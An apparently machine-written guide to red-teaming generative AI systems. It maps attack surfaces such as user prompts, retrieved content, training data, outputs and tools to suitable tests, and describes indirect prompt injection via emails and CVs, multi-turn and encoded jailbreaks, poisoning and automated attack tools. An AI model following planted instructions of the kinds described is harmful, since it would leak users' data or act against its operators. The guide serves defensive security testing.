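# Matching adversarial tests to the attack surfaces of generative AI systems

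## Parts of a generative AI system and the terms used in testing it

Adversarial testing of generative AI means attacking, with the owner's permission, a system that produces text, images, code or other content, to learn how it fails. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software around the model fetches documents, blocks certain requests, runs other programs and displays the answer. An attacker can target any of these parts, and testing one part reveals little about the others.

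### One request from start to finish

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a financial assistant as an example. A user asks the assistant for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020. The developer has already written a system prompt, a standing set of instructions (here, to be helpful and concise) that the software puts before the conversation. The question is the user message. Many systems check this message with an input filter before the main model receives it, and drop whatever the filter flags. The filter is often a second model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless.

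The model's training data may not include ACME's accounts, so a search program picks passages that seem relevant from a store of documents and adds them to the text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives one long text, called its context, which contains the system prompt, the question and the passages. It writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

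Suppose the user had also wanted the figure emailed to a colleague. The model cannot send email itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software reads the tool call, runs the mail program and adds the result to the context, and then the model runs again. A system that repeats this loop for several steps and chooses its own actions is an agent. The final answer passes through an output filter, if the system has one, and then goes to a destination such as a chat window, web page, database or command line.

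A tester who has access only to the model sees only the middle of this route and can miss flaws elsewhere in the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. One of them, a video-processing service, used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. A specially made video file could get the server to send requests to internal resources that no outsider should reach. The flaw did not involve the AI model, so no prompt would have revealed it.

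In another operation, the model was involved in one part of a multi-step attack. The team used prompts in a language with little training text to learn the names of internal Python functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then executed the script, which extracted private user data. The same attack on the model alone produces a few lines of harmless code, because there are no functions to call and no data to take.

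Testing the model alone can also overstate the danger, because the finished product's input filter may block a prompt that works on the bare model. The stakes also depend on the use. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records. Their cases are a company's own selection, and they give no count of how often the weakness lay outside the model, so the cases show that flaws outside the model exist but not how common they are.

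### One channel for instructions and data

In the financial assistant, the developer's instructions, the user's question and a passage from a third party's web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in the system marks which tokens are instructions to follow and which are only text to read.

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language model applications to this fact, and they compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can control the database. Someone attacking a language model similarly writes instructions in a place meant for content. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes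 a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for an interview, and the model approves it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can also be fixed. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the user's text separately, so the database never executes that text. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can wrap outside content in tags, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. He calls the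 model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older security term "confused deputy", which means a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

In his December 2025 post, he argues from how the models work, without measurements, that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely did. Vassilev and colleagues would not dispute much of this. They also write that current defences do not give full protection and that designers may have to assume injection is possible. The disagreement is over what the analogy with SQL injection leads people to expect.

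The difference between SQL injection and prompt injection matters to testers, though. A tester can check that a parameterised query has fixed an SQL injection by running the attack again and watching it fail. Repeating a prompt injection after a fix shows only that the wordings tried so far no longer work, and there are endless others. So it also makes sense to test what happens after an injection succeeds. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

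### Attack surfaces and threat models

NIST's glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. People also use the term for a single point, such as the prompt or the document store, so one system can have several attack surfaces. The second usage is more convenient for testing because each point needs its own tests.

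To know whom to imitate, a tester needs a threat model as well as a list of attack surfaces. A threat model states who attacks, what access and knowledge they have, and what counts as success. NIST's *threat modeling* entry is broader and also covers the defending side. Bullwinkel and colleagues build their threat model from the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact, and illustrate it with an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer, the method is an email containing a hidden instruction, the weakness is the model's poor ability to distinguish instructions from user data, and the impact is a malicious link in the summary and the consequences of clicking it. The actor need not be hostile, so the team also plays ordinary users who trigger failures by accident.

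For what an attacker can do, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities.

- Query access: the attacker can send prompts and see the replies. For example, a user asks the assistant to repeat everything in the conversation so far and gets the hidden system prompt back.
- Resource control: the attacker can change material that the system reads while it runs, as the job candidate did with the CV.
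- Training data control: the attacker can insert or change some of the data from which the model learns. For example, someone buys a web domain that a public training set links to and replaces the pages there.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, the learned numbers (also called weights) that determine its behaviour. For example, someone takes a model with openly available weights and trains it further until it stops refusing requests.

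They also name four goals. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system properly, for example through a hidden instruction that makes the assistant do a long, pointless task before each answer. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should, such as a false summary of a source. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, for example by making a mail assistant forward private messages to the attacker's inbox. Misuse, the goal they add for generative AI, means bypassing restrictions set by the system's owner, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model produce what its developer restricted.

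Who is harmed depends on the type of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. When the attack is in a document, the user is often the victim, and a tester who only plays a hostile user will miss it. An attacker can also use the same capability for different goals. For example, hidden text in a web page can be used equally well to attack availability, integrity or privacy.

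Tests also differ in how much the tester knows about the system. In black-box testing, the tester sees little beyond inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights and internals. Gray-box testing covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. With white-box access, the tester can use the weights to calculate which change to a prompt will most increase the chance of a forbidden reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues are unenthusiastic about such methods because they are expensive, most commercial systems do not give the access they need, and in the team's experience simple hand-written prompts often work just as well. This is a good reason to try simple prompts first, but a weaker reason to skip white-box testing altogether. Vassilev and colleagues note that attack strings found on a model with open weights can carry over to closed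 ones, so an attacker may be able to use white-box methods against a product that does not expose its weights.

### Five kinds of test

People use the names of tests loosely. A vendor's "red teaming" may be a fixed list of prompts, for example, so it helps to ask what goes into a test and what comes out.

| Kind of test | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of prompts or tasks and a scoring rule | A score that allows comparison between models |
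| Vulnerability scan | A target and a stock of known weaknesses or probes | A list of possible weaknesses |
| Red teaming | A system, a goal, and people with time and tools | Particular failures and the steps that produce them, sometimes of a kind nobody had listed |
| Penetration test | A system, skilled testers and agreed limits | Evidence of whether an attacker can get past the defences, and how far |
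| Model inspection | The trained model itself, before deployment | A judgement on whether someone has tampered with it |

Benchmarking and red teaming are the two terms people most often confuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that a benchmark measures kinds of harm that were already defined when it was written, while red teaming can find new kinds but takes far more human effort. What a red team finds can then be used in later benchmarks.

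The distinction between a scan and a penetration test comes from ordinary computer security. NIST (2008) lists scanning as a technique for identifying potential vulnerabilities and penetration testing as a technique for confirming that they exist. According to a NIST security control quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a penetration test goes beyond automated scanning and needs testers with demonstrable skill, who work within limits of time and resources. By one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

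This distinction is less clear for language models. Garak and PyRIT are open-source tools for finding weaknesses in models. When an automated probe gets a forbidden answer out of a model, it has already confirmed the weakness, but not whether an attacker could do anything with that answer in the finished system. PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team develops and uses, also runs attacks that adapt over several turns, so it can serve for a quick scan or as part of a long red-teaming operation.

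Model inspection differs from the other tests because the tester examines the model for signs of poisoning and does not need to simulate an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method that trains a second model to recognise tampered ones, which requires thousands of specially made example models. They also caution that most defences of this kind were designed for image classifiers and for fixed triggers (the inputs that set off hidden behaviour), so a clean result on a language model may be unreliable. Testers decide which kind of test suits each surface during planning.

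### Success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. It means little without knowing how successes are counted. For example, a tester might send each of 200 prompts ten times. The rate can be far higher if a prompt counts as a success when any of its ten tries works than if each of the 2,000 replies counts separately.

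Repetition matters because models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An even chance takes 69 tries and a 95% chance takes 299, which is not many for a program that sends prompts automatically.

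By the same arithmetic, a tester who tries this attack once has a 99% chance of missing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times when they probed an image generator for gender bias, but even 50 tries would miss a 1% failure about 60% of the time.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that *p* stays put, and either assumption can fail. If the developer has set the model always to pick the likeliest token, the same prompt brings back much the same reply every time, and a hundred tries amount to one. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Averages cause trouble too. A 1% success rate over 100 different prompts may mean that one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. Whoever sends all hundred then succeeds for certain, while whoever picks one at random and repeats it a hundred times still has a 1% chance. (How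 well a test can estimate *p* in the first place is a further problem.)

How large *n* can get depends on the system around the model. Vassilev and colleagues list query caps as a possible defence. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right and the early failures may reveal the attack. These measures work best against an attacker who has to make repeated attempts through the same route. An attacker who hides text in a public web page gets another attempt each time anyone's assistant reads the page, and a per-account query cap does not limit those attempts.

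## Listing a system's attack surfaces and choosing a test for each

It works better to list the places where someone could attack the system, and then find a test for each one, than to start from a testing tool. A tester who starts from a tool usually tests only what the tool can reach, which is often just the chat window. Listing the attack surfaces and choosing the tests takes six steps.

1. Draw the data flows: everything that enters the system, everything that leaves it and everything that passes between its parts.
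2. Mark every point where an outsider can write something in or read something out.
3. Name the capability an attacker needs at that point.
4. State what would count as a failure there, in terms that somebody could observe.
5. Choose a test that is able to produce that failure.
6. Record what access the test needs and what it cannot show.

Much of this resembles the first half of the approach in *AI security testing* by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The second half is running the tests, judging the risk, fixing what failed and testing again.

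### The procedure applied to a mail assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant. An outside provider owns the model and runs it on its own servers. The company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on several thousand old emails and staff replies, so that its drafts sound like the company. An employee types a request into a panel beside the inbox. To carry it out, the assistant can read the employee's mail, search the company's documents, send messages and edit the calendar. It sends messages to colleagues without asking, but shows a confirmation button before it sends anything outside the company.

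In a drawing of this system, arrows lead into the model's context from the employee's request, emails, attachments, passages that a search program finds in documents, and whatever the mail server and calendar return after a tool call. The model produces answers, which a browser displays, and tool calls, which other software executes. A copy of each conversation goes to a log that the security staff can read. The arrows for the old emails used in fine-tuning and for the provider's original training data are easy to leave out because nothing has moved along them since launch.

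Marking the points where outsiders can write reveals some that are easy to miss. Anyone can write to the inbox. Anyone who can send a calendar invitation can put text in its description, which the assistant reads when an employee asks about tomorrow's schedule. The calendar is therefore a source of untrusted content as well as a tool. Customers may be able to upload files to a shared folder. The fine-tuning examples came from old mail, so people outside the company wrote part of the training set. Nobody wrote that mail to attack the assistant, which didn't exist yet, but if the company repeats the fine-tuning every few months with new mail, an attacker could send messages meant to end up in the training set.

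An outsider here is anyone without a right to the data or action. For the payroll folder, most of the staff are outsiders. OWASP recommends testing access controls without involving the model. The tester queries the search index with different users' credentials and checks the returned passages against the permissions on the original documents. If the index returns a salary list to an intern, the system has failed, even if the model then declines to quote it, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

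Naming the capability each attack requires gives a rough idea of how easy the attack is. Employees have query access, and anyone with an email address has resource control over the inbox at no cost. To gain training data control, an attacker must get messages into the next fine-tuning set. Model control requires the company's login to the provider's fine-tuning service.

The tester next describes the failure specifically enough to test, such as "a message goes to an outside address and contains text from a document the employee never asked about" rather than "the assistant leaks data." To detect this failure, the tester puts a canary (a unique made-up string) into a document and watches the outgoing mail for it. If the string appears there, the leak is confirmed without anyone having to interpret the chat reply. Other failures do need interpretation. OWASP mentions a car dealership's chatbot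 that a user talks into quoting a price, where the severity depends partly on whether the quote would be legally binding. A mail assistant could get its company into similar trouble by agreeing to a supplier's terms.

A test suits an attack surface if it can deliver the attack there and detect the failure. Typing a thousand jailbreak prompts into the panel does neither for the canary, because no attack arrives by email and nobody monitors what goes out. A suitable test sends a real email containing a planted instruction to a test inbox, through the spam filter and every other normal step, and then has a test employee ask for a summary of that morning's email. OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the same route as in production, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions.

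For documents, OWASP has the tester first confirm that a search returns the planted document, then check whether the model obeys its instructions. Without the first step, the tester can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or the search program never found the document. Planting instructions in documents of low relevance is also useful, because search programs sometimes return unexpected passages.

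Before running any attacks, the tester should check that the controls work under normal use. If the confirmation button doesn't appear when an employee openly asks the system to message a supplier, its absence during an attack is not evidence that the attack removed it.

The finished entry for the inbox might describe an attacker who has resource control and plants instructions in an email. The system fails if a canary appears in outgoing mail. The test sends five differently worded messages ten times each. It needs a test mailbox, a test employee and a view of the mail server's outgoing queue. It does not cover attachments, other languages, or an attacker who sees early attempts fail and rewrites them. OWASP counts an untested route as a finding, so the final report should also list the routes nobody had time to test.

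No team can give every point the same effort, so it has to choose what to test first. OWASP ranks the findings from tests on agents by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts from one session to the next, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The same criteria help to set the order of testing. An employee can restore a moved meeting but can't retrieve a contract that was emailed to a competitor. The team should therefore test the route from incoming mail to the send function first, particularly since an attacker can use it by sending one email.

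### A test for each surface

The table matches tests to the six surfaces of a typical system in the same way. A static test set, in the first row, is a list of attacks that is written before the test and stays the same however the system responds.

| Surface | Attacker capability | Suitable tests | Access needed | Evidence of failure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Query access | Static test sets, hand-written attacks, attacking models that revise their prompts over several turns | An ordinary account on the finished product, with its filters on | A reply or action that the stated rules forbid | Attacks that arrive by any other route; wordings nobody tried |
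| Content read | Resource control | Instructions planted in mail, attachments, documents and invitations | Test mailboxes and folders, and permission to plant material | A canary in the wrong place; an action the user never requested | Sources where nobody planted anything; planted text the system never retrieved |
| Training data and weights | Training data control or model control | Checks on where data and models came from, model inspection, comparison of behaviour before and after fine-tuning | Training records; for many inspection methods, the weights | Examples or files of unknown origin; behaviour that changes when a particular phrase appears | Triggers nobody guessed; the provider's own training data |
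| Outputs | Query access or resource control, through the model | Extraction prompts; harmless marked text sent to the software that receives the output | The receiving software and its logs | Private text in a reply; marked text that runs as code or loads a link | Leaks in paraphrase; receiving software that someone connects later |
| Tools | Query access or resource control, through the model | Crafted tool calls sent straight to the tool's software; whole tasks with planted instructions | Tool interfaces, test accounts and a list of permissions | A message sent, an event changed or a file opened without authority | Harmful combinations of actions that are each allowed |
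| Deployment context | Any of the four, plus ordinary access to accounts and networks | Penetration tests, permission checks between users, attack exercises with the monitoring staff | Production under agreed limits, or a faithful copy | One user reaches another's data; an attack raises no alert | Differences between the copy and the real thing; changes after the test |

The access column often determines which tests are possible. The mail assistant's company doesn't have its model's weights, because the provider hosts the model, so it can't run inspection methods that need them. It can review its own fine-tuning examples and compare how the tuned model and the provider's original respond to the same prompts, though this comparison may not reveal a backdoor in the original, because both models would have it. The company depends on the provider for any further checks.

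The tools row contains two tests that fail for different reasons. In one, the tester directly sends the calendar software a crafted call to delete another employee's event. If the event is deleted, the software lacks a permission check, and improving the model won't fix that. If the call is rejected, the tester still doesn't know whether a planted email could get the assistant to delete the user's own events, which the software would rightly allow. OWASP recommends direct calls because a system prompt instruction such as "never edit other people's calendars" doesn't enforce anything once an injection succeeds.

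### How published schemes divide the same ground

Testers can start their lists from several published schemes, but these classify attacks by different criteria, so the same attack appears under different categories.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, then by the capability the attack requires. Their index lists prompt injection under all four goals. Its fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes a route rather than a goal and includes model poisoning. The scheme helps check that a test plan covers more than misuse by hostile users. It is less useful as a complete list because it covers only attacks that exploit the way machine learning works, and so has no category for a bug in the program that opens the mail assistant's attachments.

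The *AI Testing Guide*, an OWASP incubator project, sorts tests by the layer of the system they examine. Its repository contains 32 test cases: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. Secondary pages give other totals, such as 44 in skills.cat's *OWASP AI testing*. That page's test numbers for the application, model and infrastructure layers match the repository and come to 27, so a total of 44 would require 17 data tests, but the repository has only 5.

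The tests for one attack surface can be spread across layers, which makes it harder to divide the work among specialists by layer. Tests for poisoned training sets and runtime model poisoning are in the model layer, while the test for fine-tuning poisoning is in the infrastructure layer. Tests of the limits of an agent's behaviour are in the application layer, but those for plugin boundary violations are in infrastructure. If the mail assistant's company gave each layer to a different person, two of them would be testing the assistant's tools, perhaps without talking to each other.

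OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) names four areas to test and arranges them as phases. Testers examine the model alone, then the implementation around it (such as guardrails and document search), then the wider system with its infrastructure and suppliers, and finally the running product as it interacts with people, other agents and business processes. OWASP expects teams to do this work in stages over the model's life, not all at once or necessarily in strict order. The phases are mainly useful for deciding where a fix belongs. If the model alone reveals personal data, for instance, the developer can retrain it while another team strengthens the filter that catches such data. But the phases don't always keep tests separate. Tests of rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make, appear in the task lists for the implementation, system and runtime phases.

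OWASP has since produced a longer manual, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists version 1.0 and its eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, gives the phases as planning, reconnaissance, surface mapping, exploitation, persistence and escalation, impact, evaluation, and remediation. Surface mapping is close to the first steps of the procedure above. Testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, diagram the data flows and trust boundaries, and apply known lists of threats to the diagram. In the exploitation phase, the manual again sorts attacks by the kind of harm. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change.

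Three attacks on the mail assistant show how the schemes differ.

| Attack | Goal in Vassilev and colleagues | Layer in the OWASP AI Testing Guide | Phase in the OWASP red teaming guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions makes the assistant forward a contract to a stranger | Privacy | Application (indirect prompt injection), data (runtime exfiltration) | Implementation (tool access), system (excess agency), runtime (gaps in monitoring) |
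| Someone gets harmful examples into the next fine-tuning set | Usually integrity; also availability or privacy | Model (poisoned training sets), infrastructure (fine-tuning poisoning) | Model (security of training data) |
| An employee floods the assistant with long tasks until colleagues can't use it | Availability | Infrastructure (resource exhaustion) | Implementation, system and runtime (rate limits) |

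None of these placements is wrong, and a tester can pick one scheme as the main list and use another to look for gaps. But when a tester reports that a system "passed the model layer" or "covered privacy", readers who know a different scheme will assume a different set of tests. The tester can avoid this by naming the point of entry and the observed failure.

### Whether outputs are a surface or a consequence

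The schemes also differ on whether outputs count as an attack surface. An attacker can normally change the mail assistant's answer only through the panel, an email or some other input, so a bad output looks like the consequence of an attack elsewhere. But NIST's definition of an attack surface includes points where an attacker can extract data, and an answer is one of those.

OWASP goes further and extends the definition of an adversary to include the model itself and its output. An assistant's answer may be text copied from a stranger's email, so the browser that displays it should treat it as untrusted. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks in language model applications has an entry for improper output handling, separate from prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues take a middle position. They name output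 handling among the common practices that expose applications to attack, but their index has no attack class for it.

A test plan should list outputs in their own row. The output sink (any software that acts on a model's output) needs checking, and a tester can do this without successfully attacking the model. The tester can put a harmless piece of web code where the model's answer would go and see whether the browser runs it. If it does, the web page needs fixing, regardless of what the model did. A team that tested only inputs might never find this flaw, because the malicious emails it plants might all fail for unrelated reasons.

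A single attack can exploit weaknesses on more than one surface. For example, an email injection may produce an answer containing a malicious link, which the browser then loads. A report that lists this attack under both "content read" and "outputs" without connecting the entries makes the system look as if it had failed twice, and hides the fact that fixing either weakness might have stopped the attack.

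### People, scanners and attacking models

Each test can be run by a scanner, an attacking model or human testers. A scanner suits failures that a rule can recognise, such as a canary in the outgoing mail, and is easy to rerun after every change to the system. An attacking model writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries a better prompt, so it suits places where a real attacker would also see replies and could keep trying. Human testers are useful where no test exists yet. For example, one of them might notice that the calendar accepts text from strangers.

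Microsoft's red team drew eight lessons from its work on more than 100 products, and several apply to choosing tests. One is to start from what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a large model may understand instructions written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits, but a small one may not, in which case testing it with encoded attacks is mostly a waste of time. Another lesson is that automation covers more possible failures than people could by hand, which is why the team built PyRIT.

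The team is equally firm that testing still needs people. A model acting as judge can usually recognise hate speech, but it is less reliable about whether a medical answer is dangerous or a piece of attack code would work, so specialists have to check those. Many harms also depend on language and culture, and tests written in English by Americans will miss some of them. People also have to judge whether replies to users in distress were appropriate. The team expects the work never to finish, and recommends repeated rounds of attacking and fixing to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

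These lessons are one experienced team's judgement, not the result of an experiment comparing people with machines. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) has more numbers but doesn't make that comparison either. It describes an agent that runs attacks for a human operator. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers all work at Dreadnode, which makes the agent.

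The agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in April 2025. It had 68 goals, each involving harmful content or bias that the model should refuse to produce, and three methods of attack. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Tree of Attacks with Pruning has an attacking model write several versions of a prompt, drop the unpromising ones and build on the rest. Graph of Attacks with Pruning is a related method that searches a graph. The agent ran these with and without disguises such as role play, translation and Base64. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks made up of 7,727 individual tries, or roughly 43 tries a minute, and the operator wrote no code. The main result was an attack success rate of 85%.

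That figure is doubtful because it appears to include refusals. It matches the 573 "findings" that the tool recorded among the 674 attacks (573/674 is 85%), but the same results label only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones, and the other 253 as refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore have been refusals. Exactly 152 findings are rated low severity, and the other 421 match the total number of full and partial jailbreaks. The tool probably counted a refusal as a finding whenever the judge gave it a high enough score. Full jailbreaks alone make up 59.5% of the attacks, and including partial ones raises this to 62.5%.

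Dheekonda and colleagues report rates of 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks and 96% for Tree of Attacks. If these rates were percentages of attacks, like the headline figure, the overall rate would have to lie between 96% and 100%. It does not, so the rates for each method must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that the method achieved at least once.

The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so an error in how it identifies harmful content could have affected both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can misclassify replies and overestimate severity, and their tool lets people correct the labels. They also interpret a lower success rate for Base64 (75%) as a sign that the target model has some resistance to encoded attacks. Another possible explanation, suggested by Microsoft's lesson about small models, is that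 the target model sometimes failed to decode the request.

Nobody ran the same assessment by hand to test the subtitle's claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours". The paper acknowledges that the agent's choice of attacks has not been formally compared with an expert's, and that a comprehensive assessment takes days. Even so, no person could type 7,727 attacks in an afternoon, and 401 jailbreaks are plenty to investigate even if some of the labels are wrong. The study is decent evidence that an agent can search one surface quickly. The agent attacked one model from 2025 through user prompts, with no inbox, documents or calendar, so the study corresponds only to the first row of the table.

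Automated test results can overstate or understate a model's security. OWASP warns that a model that passes most of a tool's tests may fail others that the tool lacks, and that a model that fails may be more secure than it looks, because the tool's prompts may suit a different type of model. It recommends that people review the results for false positives and false negatives. Some tests don't need a model either to generate the attack or to be its target. For example, writing offending text by hand and feeding it to a content filter may be more efficient than first getting the model to produce it.

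For the mail assistant, the company could reasonably run a scanner against the panel after every update and an attacking model against it before major releases. Human testers would spend most of their time on the route from incoming mail to outgoing messages, where someone has to invent plausible emails and notice odd consequences. Checks on other users' documents and calendars need security staff who know how the company's permissions work. OWASP similarly says that many failures in systems with document search are configuration mistakes, which people testing only with prompts will not catch.

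### What four common tools reach

Garak, PyRIT, Inspect and AgentDojo all come up in discussions of AI red teaming, but they do different jobs and reach different surfaces.

Garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends prompts from dozens of probe categories and uses detectors to check the replies. This covers user prompts and part of the output surface. The detectors can flag suspicious web code in a reply, but can't determine whether a browser would run it. Some probes imitate prompt injection, but they place the injected text in the prompt, so passing them doesn't show how the mail assistant would handle an instruction in an incoming email. Garak tests the company's system prompt and filters only if the tester points it at the assistant's own interface rather than at the provider's model.

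PyRIT covers the same surface in more depth. Its multi-turn attacks include Crescendo, and Dheekonda and colleagues note that it handles audio, images, video and files as well as text. Its scoring methods range from simple true-or-false rules to judge models. Because PyRIT can produce files, a tester could use it to prepare a poisoned attachment. The tester would still need to do some programming to deliver the attachment to a test inbox, ask for a summary and check the outgoing mail. The operator must also decide which attacks suit the target. Dheekonda and colleagues, who are selling an alternative, consider this PyRIT's main drawback.

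Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework for writing and running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model or agent to attempt them and a way to score the result. Inspect can give an agent tools and let it work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. It can therefore test prompts, content and tools as attack surfaces, but only as far as the tester builds them into the tasks. To test the mail assistant, the tester would have to connect the real assistant to Inspect or build an imitation of it.

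AgentDojo, a research benchmark, already contains such an imitation. One of its simulated settings is an office with email, a calendar and a file store, much like the mail assistant's. The benchmark gives an agent an ordinary task and plants an instruction in something a tool returns, such as the text of an email. It then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Because this tests content and tools together, AgentDojo is the closest of the four to the route that worries the company most. But a good result only shows how a model behaves with simulated mail and tools. It doesn't cover the company's real spam filter, the confirmation button or the permissions on the payroll folder.

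None of the four is much use for testing training data and weights. A scanner might set off a backdoor if one of its prompts happened to contain the trigger, but testers shouldn't rely on that. The four also don't replace a penetration test of the servers and accounts around the model. OWASP notes that common tools mostly specialise in standalone models and web interfaces, and suggests carrying their results over to the rest of the system. A tester can try a prompt that worked on the bare model against the finished product, to see whether the filters stop it and, if they don't, what the product's tools do next. For the mail assistant, if garak finds a jailbreak in the panel, a tester could then paste it into an email.

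## Testing against prompts written by the user

Most testers begin with the chat panel because anyone with an account can type into it. An attacker there has query access and succeeds when the system produces restricted content or behaviour.

The mail assistant's provider trains the model to refuse requests such as help with malware, and the company adds rules in the system prompt, for example that the assistant must never agree to contract terms. Both sets of restrictions need testing, since a model that reliably refuses to write malware may still break the contract rule when an employee claims to be head of legal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, calls a user's attempt to override a developer's rules a direct prompt injection. Compliance with the company's rules is often easier to score. Wallace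 and colleagues use rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, so nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is.

An employee who means no harm can also get a bad result, such as a draft that threatens to sue when they asked for a firm reminder to a late supplier. To find such failures, the tester collects requests like those staff make, sends them unaltered and counts how many go wrong. The failure rate is useful here because ordinary users don't search for wording that causes failures. An attacker does, and may need only one working prompt in ten thousand. If a list mixes ordinary requests with attacks, its overall failure rate doesn't describe either group.

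### Fixed lists, disguises and conversations

A static test set takes the fewest resources. A program sends each prompt and a judge marks the reply. The tester needs only an ordinary account, and the number of prompts sent is the length of the list times the number of repeats. HarmBench, a public collection of requests for help with weapons, phishing and other harms, is a common starting point, but the list should also suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) proposes separate success rates for prompts inside and outside an application's subject, so that a banking chatbot's score doesn't depend on questions its customers wouldn't ask.

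If no attack succeeds, the tester has learned only that these wordings fail against this version. That is still useful to know after an update, because an old jailbreak may have started working again. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, mentions this kind of regression test alongside new rounds of automated attacks.

The tester can extend the list by disguising each prompt with role play, a cipher, Base64 or another language. This multiplies the number of prompts, but the tester still doesn't use the model's responses to revise them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed disguises to 7,826 harmful requests and sent them to two Anthropic models. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco concludes that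 obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models.

A null result with standard encodings rules out little beyond those encodings, because they are a known set that developers can train against. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who attacked deployed safeguards. Ciphers appear in 19 of the 28, and some of the jailbreaks combine several tricks. The collection doesn't show how many attempts failed before each success, but it does show that experts still find ciphers useful. Similarly, a null result in English rules out little about other languages. Srivastava and colleagues cite JailBench, a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English sets had missed.

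Plain rewording can work better than any code. Franco also had a model rewrite each request once, without seeing any reply, using persuasion such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical scenario. The rewrites succeeded on 3.00% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against the newer Fable 5.1.

Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo use each reply to move closer to the forbidden request, and back up after a refusal. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a chat about debugging software that drifts towards malware. The tester needs an account that keeps the conversation history, and each attempt takes perhaps ten or twenty messages. If every attempt fails, the tester should check whether the conversations came close to the forbidden request, because an overly cautious attacker can spend twenty turns without testing the safeguards. An attacker can also divide a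 task between separate conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists better handling of context across conversations among the improvements to Astra's safeguards.

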